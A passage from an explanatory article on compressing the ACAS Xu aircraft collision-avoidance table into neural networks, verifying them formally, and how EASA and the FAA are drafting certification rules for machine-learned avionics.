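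*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the resulting table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven quantities define each entry: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each entry holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and left or right turns at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

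The table has 120 million entries with five scores each. At four bytes per score, it takes up 2.4 GB, even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a German Aerospace Center study, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run the system. Recent flight management computers have 512 MB. Manufacturers could fit more memory, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues looked for a version that would take less than 120 MB.

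### Squeezing the table into a network

Their network takes the seven quantities and returns the five scores. It has about 600,000 weights and occupies 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Its advisory differs from the table's at 2.02 per cent of the entries.

The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that favoured the wrong advisory. It then preserved the table's turn advisories 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under an ordinary penalty.

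The network was also fifty times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one runs at a time. In simulation, the first set of small networks led to 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. Two changes to the training lowered this to 1.45. The difference from the table is too small to call the networks safer, although the researchers show individual encounters in which a network does better because its scores vary smoothly between the table's entries.

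The low average error is somewhat misleading, because most of the table is "clear of conflict", which is easy to copy. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the published small networks with the table. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57 to 70 per cent of those that call for a turn. (The 90 to 94 per cent above is for the single large network.) Five networks out of 45 is a small sample, and the comparison counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as a mismatch, just like a turn the wrong way. The result still matters, because the system is installed for the situations that call for a turn.

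### Searching for a counterexample

Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulating millions of encounters cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all of them. Formal verification, a mathematical proof covering every input in a stated set, is meant to fill this gap. The invented gear-warning network is small enough to show how it works. With the wheels up and the height h in hundreds of feet, that network calculates:

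```
a = max(0, 6 − h)
b = max(0, 2 − h)
score = a − 4b − 1
```

It warns if the score is positive.

An engineer first states a property, for example that the network warns at every height from the ground to just below 500 feet when the wheels are up. The verification tool then looks for a violation, which here means a height with 0 ≤ h < 5 and a score of zero or less. If it finds one, the engineer can examine that failure. If it shows that none exists, the property holds at every height in the range, including heights nobody tested.

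The only awkward part of the calculation is "max", because it has a bend in it. Each unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once the tool has settled which units are on, what remains is a set of linear inequalities, and fast methods for solving those have existed for decades. Unit a needs no guesswork, since 6 − h is greater than 1 at every height below 500 feet and the unit is therefore always on. Unit b leaves two cases:

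- At 200 feet and above, b is off. The score is (6 − h) − 1 = 5 − h, which is positive for every h below 5, so there is no violation.
- Below 200 feet, b is on. The score is (6 − h) − 4(2 − h) − 1 = 3h − 3, which is zero or less whenever h is 1 or less.

The tool reports a height, such as 50 feet, that exposes the fault the engineers' tests missed. If they retrain the network and the −4 becomes −2, the score below 200 feet is 1 + h, which is always positive, so the tool proves the property. The engineers can do all this without knowing what unit b is for.

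Each added unit doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. The tool represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only if it has already repaired that unit five times. It also narrows the range of each variable as it works, which can show that a unit must be on, as with unit a. After splitting about a tenth of the units, it could often determine the states of all the others this way.

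Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method still grows exponentially on the hardest instances.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tried their tool on the 45 small networks, which have 300 units each.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
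| 2. In the same situation, "clear" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. Never "clear" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. Never "clear" when a slower intruder is close ahead and flying the same way | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. Strong right turn for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
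| 6. "Clear" when the intruder is sufficiently far away | 1 | Proved |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, either "clear" or weak left again | 1 | Counterexample |
| 9. Strong left turn for a nearby intruder, even after a weak right turn | 1 | Proved |
| 10. "Clear" for a far-away intruder, in a different network from property 6 | 1 | Proved |

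This was a large advance in 2017, when dedicated tools could handle only very small networks. It was also slow, and property 6 alone took about 50 hours. The tool used rounded arithmetic for speed, so "proved" needs a qualification. Katz and colleagues added checks on the rounding error but accepted that these did not guarantee a sound result.

A counterexample may mean that either the network or the property is wrong. After finding that 35 networks violated property 2, the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8, however, was a real error in which the network departed from the table. Boniol and colleagues have since confirmed that the table satisfies the property.

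Boniol and colleagues also report that the table violates several of the other properties, but this conflicts with the 2017 results less than they suggest. The table fails properties 5 and 7 only after certain turn advisories, whereas Katz and colleagues tested them only after "clear of conflict", where the table passes. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues' method discards. Still, it is easy to write a sensible-sounding property that the best available policy violates, and an engineer without a table to check it against may not find out.

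Verification tools have since improved but still have limits. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports checking the same ten properties with a newer exact tool, which still ran out of time on three networks for property 2. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison that concluded that no existing tool for this problem was both complete (able to settle every question it accepts) and able to handle larger networks. In August 2026, they judged that formal tools could give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody had used them to prove full agreement with a table.

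### A correct advisory and a safe encounter

Property 3 prohibits the network from advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft. Its formal definition covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. If the two aircraft are at the same height, every one of these encounters ends in a near collision even though the network has the property.

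Even with more time, a correct advisory every second may not be enough to prevent a collision. If the network issues advisories for a strong left turn, then a strong right turn, then left again, each one satisfies the rule against "clear of conflict", but the aircraft flies roughly straight.

To prove that an encounter ends safely, engineers must use closed-loop verification, which accounts for how the aircraft moves and how each new position affects the next advisory. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the goal as showing that the system cannot reach any unsafe state within a given time.

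Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from every possible near collision and calculated where the two aircraft would have been one second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the near collision, then went back another second, and so on. If this process reaches a position where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision. If no positions are left before then, the system is safe. To keep the number of positions finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid, and used a finer grid whenever the proof failed.

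The researchers assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, let the aircraft collide. They could prove safety only for the rounded version and with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. These networks copied an early prototype, so the result does not show that ACAS Xu is unsafe as the current standards define it. It does show that the ten properties had established little about collisions.

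### Storing the mistakes

When a complete table exists, engineers can avoid choosing properties. They compare the network with the table at every entry and store each entry that the network gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if the situation is not listed. This arrangement, called a safety net, relies on a list of known mistakes, whereas a runtime monitor checks a system by a separate and simpler rule.

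A table of correct answers for the original gear-warning network, with the −4, has 42 entries if it covers every 50 feet from 0 to 1,000, with the wheels up and with the wheels down. The network is wrong at three of them, at 0, 50 and 100 feet with the wheels up. The safety net stores the correct answers for those three and leaves the other 39 to the network, so the combination is right at all 42. With a worse network, the combination would still be right at every entry, but the stored list would be longer.

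Now suppose the aircraft is at 480 feet with its wheels up. The table has no entry for 480, so the system rounds to 500, where the correct output is no warning. But the requirement is a warning anywhere below 500 feet, and the network alone would have given one, since its score at 480 feet is 0.2. The system is therefore wrong everywhere between 475 and 500 feet, even though it is right at every entry in the table. Spacing the entries every 10 feet would shrink this gap to 5 feet but would require about five times as many entries.

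Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one horizontal and one vertical. They divided the horizontal problem among 40 networks, each covering 53,792 table entries, and the vertical problem among nine networks, each covering 4,053,465. To find the best design, they varied the depth, width and type of the networks and trained every variant five times. They trained and tested on the same data. The data include every entry, so the networks never have to generalise to unseen ones. Otherwise, using the same data would be a serious mistake because it would hide poor generalisation.

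| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Total entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from a 4 GiB table | About 860 times | About 18 times |

Both safety nets would fit into 512 MB. On a workstation they return an advisory in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and the system needs only one per second. Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive comparison also satisfies several of the objectives in Europe's draft rules for learned components, whatever the network's design.

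### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only at the entries, as in the gear-warning example. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the space between entries to future work. An earlier group, whose work they describe, covered that space by dividing the range of situations into 304,000 boxes and using verification tools to check each box as a whole. It stored the boxes where the tools could not confirm the network's answers. However, the group obtained its guarantee only for a single speed for each aircraft and for aircraft already at the same height.

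The claimed memory savings also deserve some suspicion. The comparison uses the real system's 4 GiB table, but the safety nets reproduce much smaller tables for simplified systems. At one byte per entry, a plain list of the correct advisories would take about 2 MiB for the simplified horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter format would cut the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. But half a byte is enough to encode any of the nine advisories, which would cut the plain vertical list to about 17 MiB. The study shows that a safety net can be exact, but does not yet show that it saves memory.

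The real test would be a table for the full specifications, which nobody has tried. The simplified horizontal system, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to about 1,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would need 1.2 billion entries per network, about 22,000 times as many as they used, and the full vertical system about 32 times as many. If 40 horizontal networks still got 0.35 per cent of their entries wrong, there would be 168 million mistakes to store. Even in the tighter format, those would take more than 2 GB, and a table of that size was the original problem. The error rate on the larger task could be higher or lower.

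These safety nets also keep only the best advisory and discard the scores. ACAS Xu uses the scores to handle imprecise sensors, by adding them up over several positions where the intruder might be, and to combine its advice when there are several intruders. A safety net without scores is exact for one intruder in a known position.

Boniol and colleagues' method has the same limitation with several intruders, but it doesn't use a neural network. They turned the horizontal table into binary decision diagrams, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the digits of each entry's coordinates and merge all branches that lead to the same results. This works well because neighbouring entries usually have the same advisory. Five tables of 944 MB each shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, with the correct advisory at every entry. Part of that reduction comes from dropping the scores, but even a table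 without them would take about 94 MB. For a single intruder, this looks like a better solution than a safety net, and it suggests that a neural network may not be the best way to compress a table.

The diagrams are hardly more readable, though. As a program they run to about 1.5 million lines, too many to review by eye, so Boniol and colleagues checked the program's output against every entry in the table.

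### What the table replaces

A certifier can't interpret the weights of a collision-avoidance network, but doesn't need to if the network has a safety net. The table is a complete specification, so the requirement is to give the same advisory as the table, and a computer can check every entry. Tracing requirements to individual weights or explaining what each unit does would add little to that check.

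Someone still has to understand how the table was made, because a network that copies it perfectly also copies any mistake its designers made in choosing the costs or modelling how aircraft move. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, using the table still led to 1.47 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, so "100 per cent correct" means that the network agrees with the table, not that it is collision-free. The pilot needs some understanding too, because the German study's concept of operations requires the pilot to judge whether an advisory is safe before carrying it out, without being given the reasons for it.

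Camera images have no such table. Even at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible images, too many to store. The bigger problem is that no calculation gives the right answer for a photograph of a street, whereas dynamic programming can calculate the right advisory for an encounter.

Formal verification does not require a table, and researchers are extending it to networks that process images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, proposes a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. It is hard to find a property to prove about such networks because no formula defines a pedestrian. A common substitute is local robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input alters the answer. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points in one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, no change up to the largest size they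 tried altered the advisory, while at the other two some change half that size did. For a photograph, the equivalent proof would show that no slight change in pixel brightness turns "pedestrian" into "empty road". Such a proof would be useful, but it would depend on someone having labelled the photograph correctly and would not apply to other photographs.

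## Aviation's first rules for neural networks

Airliners built in Europe or the United States usually have to satisfy regulators on both sides of the Atlantic, chiefly the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Neither agency had rules for machine-learned components when companies began proposing to use them, and both learned from small examples. These included a camera system that finds runways, for which nobody could tabulate the right answers in advance, and a system that recommends cruising altitudes, for which a computer can calculate the right answers.

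### A camera that finds the runway

In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight software, studied how a neural network for visual landing guidance might meet aviation's safety rules. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), which carries the company's own announcement, the study showed that neural networks are feasible in safety-critical equipment. A second study, finished in May 2021, covered a camera system that detects other aircraft. The FAA also worked with Daedalean on runway guidance.

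In a system of this kind, a camera takes several pictures a second, and ordinary software trims and resizes them. The network, which is the only trained part, turns the brightness of the pixels into a score for whether a runway is in view and the positions of the runway's four corners. Ordinary software then compares the corners with the runway's known length and width to calculate the aircraft's position, and smooths the result over successive pictures.

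Small errors in that step can matter greatly. Suppose each picture is 2,000 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view. From 3 kilometres away, a runway 30 metres wide is only about 17 pixels across. If the network places one side of the runway a pixel too far out, the calculated distance is about 160 metres too short. From 500 metres away, the same error makes it about 5 metres too short.

Engineers can specify this network's output exactly. Surveyors have measured the positions of the runway's corners, and instruments on a test aircraft record the camera's position and angle, so engineers can use geometry to calculate the correct output for every recorded picture. They can't do this for a pedestrian detector, because a person has to decide what each picture shows.

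The input is hard to specify. A requirement has to state in which pictures the network must find a runway and in which it must not. A description such as "a long grey four-sided shape with a white line down the middle and a number at each end" fails when the runway is grass, when snow hides the paint, or when low sun turns wet tarmac white. A motorway also fits much of the description, and a closed runway marked with painted crosses may fit all of it. An engineer can add a clause for each of these cases but can never know that the list is complete. If it were complete, a programmer could use it to write a conventional detector, and the network would be unnecessary.

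The operational design domain helps by narrowing the claim. Limiting it to daylight approaches to paved runways, within 3 kilometres and 10 degrees of the centreline, would exclude many of the difficult images. Distance and angle are easy to check in flight. Checking that the markings are in good condition is harder, and the network's developers may need a second learned component to do it.

The network is frozen in service. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri, in an interview for the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, that the company tests the trained algorithm on a separate dataset and locks it before loading it into the aircraft. New data may lead to an improved version, which the company can install as an update.

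### An adviser on cruising height

An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most efficient height rises. Wind and temperature also affect that height. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a height to the pilot, who can ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins used a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. The function is at assurance level D because bad advice would mostly waste fuel.

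The FAA handled Collins's neural network through an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle a certification question that existing guidance does not cover. Collins described the network's design and operational design domain, then the training data and how it had gathered them, and finally the test results. They agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved the issue paper. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Collins had to meet the usual standard of rigour even though the network was only a small part of a larger program.

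Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a pathfinder and conclude that applicants can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. (One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.) The project is good evidence for that at level D, but it avoided the hardest problems. Collins could presumably check the network against the slower algorithm in as many situations as it liked, much as researchers checked the collision-avoidance networks against a table. Level D also exempts applicants from testing low-level requirements and measuring structural coverage, which DO-178C requires at higher levels and which are among the hardest requirements to apply to neural networks. An applicant certifying a runway camera at level C would face all of these problems.

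An issue paper also settles only what evidence will count. The applicant still has to produce that evidence for each piece of equipment.

### How much authority the machine has

EASA wrote general guidance before approving any product. The guidance sorts applications by how the system shares authority with people, using a scale separate from assurance levels A to E. The main levels below come from EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The sublevels follow the explanation by Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The runway examples are invented.

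| AI level | Relationship with people | Possible use of a runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Handles information with no link to decisions | Sorting landing footage after the flight |
| 1A | Assists a person | Outlining the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Assists a person's decision | Suggesting that the pilot abandon the landing |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person who oversees it | Steering the approach while the pilot watches |
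| 2B | Collaborates with a person who oversees it | Steering the approach and sharing other tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Landing with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Landing with no supervisor |

A system with a low AI level can still pose a high risk. If a Level 1 system draws the outline around a taxiway and a tired pilot follows it, the result could be as bad as if the system had been steering. EASA told Halldale that it therefore adjusts the assurance requirements for safety impact as well as authority. In its Asia-Pacific paper, EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people may trust a system too much or too little.

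The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this scale. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it cautioned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is critical. Level 2 systems take decisions and actions under human oversight, so the objection also applies to systems with much less autonomy than the fully automatic landing. Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping pilots in charge, but EASA shares their worry that oversight could exist in name only.

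### Learning assurance

EASA calls the evidence it wants "learning assurance". Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough, and be robust to small disturbances in its inputs. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on "unseen operational data" after training on samples.

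Aviation engineers usually draw the development of conventional software as a V. They work down the left side from requirements through design to code, then up the right side through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. The first Daedalean study added a second V for training, which turned the diagram into a W. For a runway camera, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers state what the network must do, for example place every corner within two pixels in 99.9 per cent of pictures from the operational design domain.
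2. They gather and label pictures, check them against written quality requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train several versions on the training set, compare them on the validation set, and freeze the best.
4. They run the frozen network on the test set, which has played no part until now. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not made it worse.
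6. They install it with the rest of the system and test the whole against the original requirements.

Much of the new work falls in the second step. EASA told Halldale that the data must accurately represent the conditions of use and that the sets must be independent of each other. Independence is easy to get wrong with video. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so if software assigns pictures to the three sets at random, the test set will contain many near copies of the training pictures. The network then gets an excellent score that is little evidence of how it would perform at a new airport. Keeping whole airports out of the training set would make the test harder and its score a better measure of that performance.

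Collecting representative data also takes planning. Five kinds of light, four of weather, three of runway surface and six bands of distance make 360 combinations, and each needs pictures. There will probably be too few pictures of snow at dusk. The data can be complete only for the conditions somebody thought to list. If nobody listed smoke from a wildfire, filling all 360 combinations will not reveal that it is missing.

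Developers must keep records that connect each version of the network to its data and training run, but EASA prefers that they rely on the training software as little as possible. If they claim credit for the training process, arguing that it reliably produces a safe network, they must qualify the software by showing that it is fit for that purpose. They can avoid this by claiming no credit and checking the frozen network instead. This approach is sensible for faults that a check can find, but if a bug in the training software makes the network generalise badly to snow, a test set without snow will not expose it.

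The last two steps guard against errors that the conversion introduces. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers have to compare the converted network with the original after integration, because checking software and hardware items one at a time cannot establish that the networks match. If a manufacturer later changes the aircraft's computer, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, and the developers must determine which parts of the evidence to renew.

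### What a million pictures can show

One of EASA's objectives calls for quantified generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how often the network will be wrong in use, calculated from how often it was wrong in tests. The simplest kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

Suppose that a frozen network is wrong on a fraction e of n independent test pictures, and that its true error rate is p. The test is misleading if p is much larger than e. Hoeffding's inequality gives:

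```
probability that p exceeds e by t or more  ≤  exp(−2nt²)
```

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n). With a million pictures, t is about 0.0012. If the network got 0.20 per cent of them wrong, its true error rate is below about 0.32 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

| Independent test pictures | Margin above the observed error rate | Limit if there were no errors |
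|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 percentage points | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.12 percentage points | 3 in a million |
| 100 million | 0.012 percentage points | 3 in 100 million |

The last column is far stricter because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every error rate, including 50 per cent, where chance affects the result most. When a test of n pictures produces no errors, the rule for failure-free flight hours also applies and gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n. In a test of a million pictures, one error would raise that limit to about 4.7 in a million, and ten errors to about 17 in a million.

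A limit of three errors per million pictures would still allow about one error every nine hours of use, because a camera taking ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. Smoothing should remove an isolated bad picture. However, engineers cannot treat errors as independent and multiply their probabilities together, because glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next thirty.

The requirement that samples be independent causes more difficulty than the formula itself. At ten a second, a million pictures are only about 28 hours of video, or about 560 approaches of three minutes each. Pictures within an approach are so similar that it is safer to count approaches, and 560 without a failure would show only that fewer than about 0.5 per cent fail. If the same million pictures came from approaches to 40 airports and the question is whether the network works at a new one, the relevant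 sample is 40 and the limit rises to about 7 per cent of airports.

All these figures also assume that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as the test set. Suppose the test set has no snow, but one approach in 1,000 involves snow and the network fails on every one of those. The true error rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the limit suggested by an error-free test on a million independent pictures. A larger test set without snow would make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure.

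Developers can also spoil a test set by using it to choose between networks. If they try 1,000 versions on the million pictures and keep the best, its score will be partly luck, and a margin that covers all 1,000 grows to √(ln 20,000 / 2n), or about 0.0022. It is difficult to get a useful bound from the training data alone for the same reason. Training could have produced any setting of the weights, so the margin has to cover them all. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With a million training pictures, the formula gives a margin of 330 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. A network with only 100 weights would have a margin of about 3 percentage points. Mathematicians have tighter methods than this crude count, but it shows one advantage of a compact network like the cruise adviser.

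EASA knows its objective is difficult to meet. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to satisfy the learning-assurance objectives. The project covered generalisation, data completeness and robustness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants will typically combine varied and difficult tests with theoretical analysis, so no single bound has to support the whole case.

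### When nobody can fully explain the model

The separate explanations that EASA wants for developers and for users would look quite different in practice.

Developers of a runway camera might use a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the network's output. If the maps show that the network depends on the approach lights in front of the runway, the engineers have reason to expect it to perform poorly at airfields without them. They can then gather more pictures from such airfields and retrain the network. They still have to test their suspicion, because a heat map does not show how the network will behave on the next picture.

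Pilots need much less detail, and they need it immediately. EASA's definition of explainability includes appropriate timing, which on final approach means a second or two. An outline of the runway over the camera picture would probably work better than a heat map, because the pilot can compare it with the view through the windscreen. The display should also show when conditions have moved outside the operational design domain. Systems that advise on slower decisions can give more detail. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the system is meant to let crews trace the software's reasoning.

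Investigators can use the same information after a flight. EASA's guidance calls for recorded data to monitor whether the system is being used safely, support continuing safety assessment, and help explain accidents.

A large network may remain hard to understand despite all this. EASA's 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2, lists "limits to human comprehension" among the problems developers must handle. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, when nobody can fully follow a model's internal logic, EASA expects the applicant to add safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. EASA can therefore accept a network that nobody fully understands if other measures limit the harm.

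In a runway system, ordinary software could compare the position calculated from the camera with the one from satellite navigation. It could reject runway corners that imply an impossible jump since the last picture, and withdraw the guidance if the disagreement persists. Engineers can design these checks without understanding the network. But the comparison with satellite navigation is useless when someone is jamming the signal, which is when a camera would be most valuable, and the check for jumps will not catch a network that steadily tracks a taxiway instead of the runway.

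The European Cockpit Association takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. Applied literally to the network's weights, this standard would exclude the runway camera even as an aid to the pilot. The association also wants systems to be open to scrutiny after a failure, which EASA's recording requirements partly address. EASA's position seems more workable for cameras, but it requires regulators to judge, without a formula, how much extra protection is enough to make up for missing explanation.

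### The FAA's measurements

The FAA began later, holding technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and drawing on them for a roadmap published in 2024. In the roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing safety processes where they work and to devise new methods only where they clearly do not. The agency favours starting with low-risk functions. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience, and the first approvals will cover only frozen networks.

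The roadmap also warns against personifying AI, so "the AI decided" is no defence, and the people who designed and developed the system remain accountable for what it does. Applicants will have to show that people can understand or oversee the system's decisions and trace them to requirements. This approach is in tension with the Defense Science Board's suggestion that machines might qualify much as people do, with training histories and service records. EASA has been less strict about personifying language, and its 2024 guidance called Level 2 "human-AI teaming".

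In its meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements based on these characteristics and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the example requirements, for a cruise adviser, are invented.

| Characteristic | What it covers | Possible requirement |
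|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected answers in the data | Within 1,000 feet of the slower algorithm's answer in 99 per cent of cases |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | No advice if the aircraft is heavier than the data covered |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Average extra fuel from bad advice below 0.1 per cent |
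| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95 per cent confidence in the fuel figure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A one-knot change in wind never moves the advice by more than 2,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples for every band of weight, wind and temperature |

Such measurements could catch the fault in the invented gear warning. With the wheels up, its score rises by 1 for every 100 feet of descent, as it should, until the aircraft reaches 200 feet. Below that, the score falls by 3 for every 100 feet of descent. An engineer who required the score never to fall as the aircraft descends would find the fault by measuring sensitivity, without testing at 50 feet or working out what each unit does. A check of data completeness would also reveal that the data contained no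 examples below 100 feet.

The FAA's definition of behaviour would be less helpful because it counts any output inside the operational design domain as intended. Silence at 50 feet would therefore count as intended behaviour, despite being wrong.

### Judging the process or the product

Since 2019 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that writes avionics standards, has been drafting a standard for machine learning, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C as a way to show that software is acceptable, and the committee hopes they will accept the new standard in the same way. Without a common standard, manufacturers might have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

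The draft also uses the W-shaped process and learning assurance. It treats one or more networks and the software that prepares their data as a single unit, between the aircraft system above and the ordinary software and hardware below. The existing standards would still govern everything outside that unit.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process and pays less attention to evaluating the finished product. The objection seems strange at first, because the FAA has long relied on DO-178C, which also judges software largely by its development process.

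A sound development process gives a regulator less assurance about a trained network than about a program written by engineers. A reviewer can confirm that the developers collected, labelled and divided the data properly and still be unable to predict how the network will behave. Two training runs on the same data may produce networks that fail on different images, even though the paperwork for both is identical. The FAA is right to want evidence about the particular network that will fly.

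The committee would probably dispute the description of its work. It called its approach performance-based in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, and said that a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. That is an odd way to describe a component with an expected error rate, since a network that misses one runway in 10,000 could still meet its requirement. The committee also said in the presentation that safety in machine learning means performance at agreed thresholds, which is closer to the FAA's view.

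Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. The six measurements depend on the data behind them, and only an inspection of the process can show that a test set was independent of the training set. The disagreement seems to be mainly about emphasis, but it affects where an applicant spends money, and two regulators that emphasise different evidence can cause a good deal of duplicated work.

### The position in late 2026

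EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told Halldale that the proposal does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change.

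The proposal is not yet law. Ryan reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September. A second proposal, originally due in 2026, is meant to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those for aircraft design, pilot licensing and ground handling.

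EASA's guidance goes further than its proposed rules. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which works from written rules and facts).

The joint standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was dealing with about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. (The page also says that AI software has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is not true of the frozen networks that the standard's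 first issue covers.) EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and it published its first proposal before the standard was ready.

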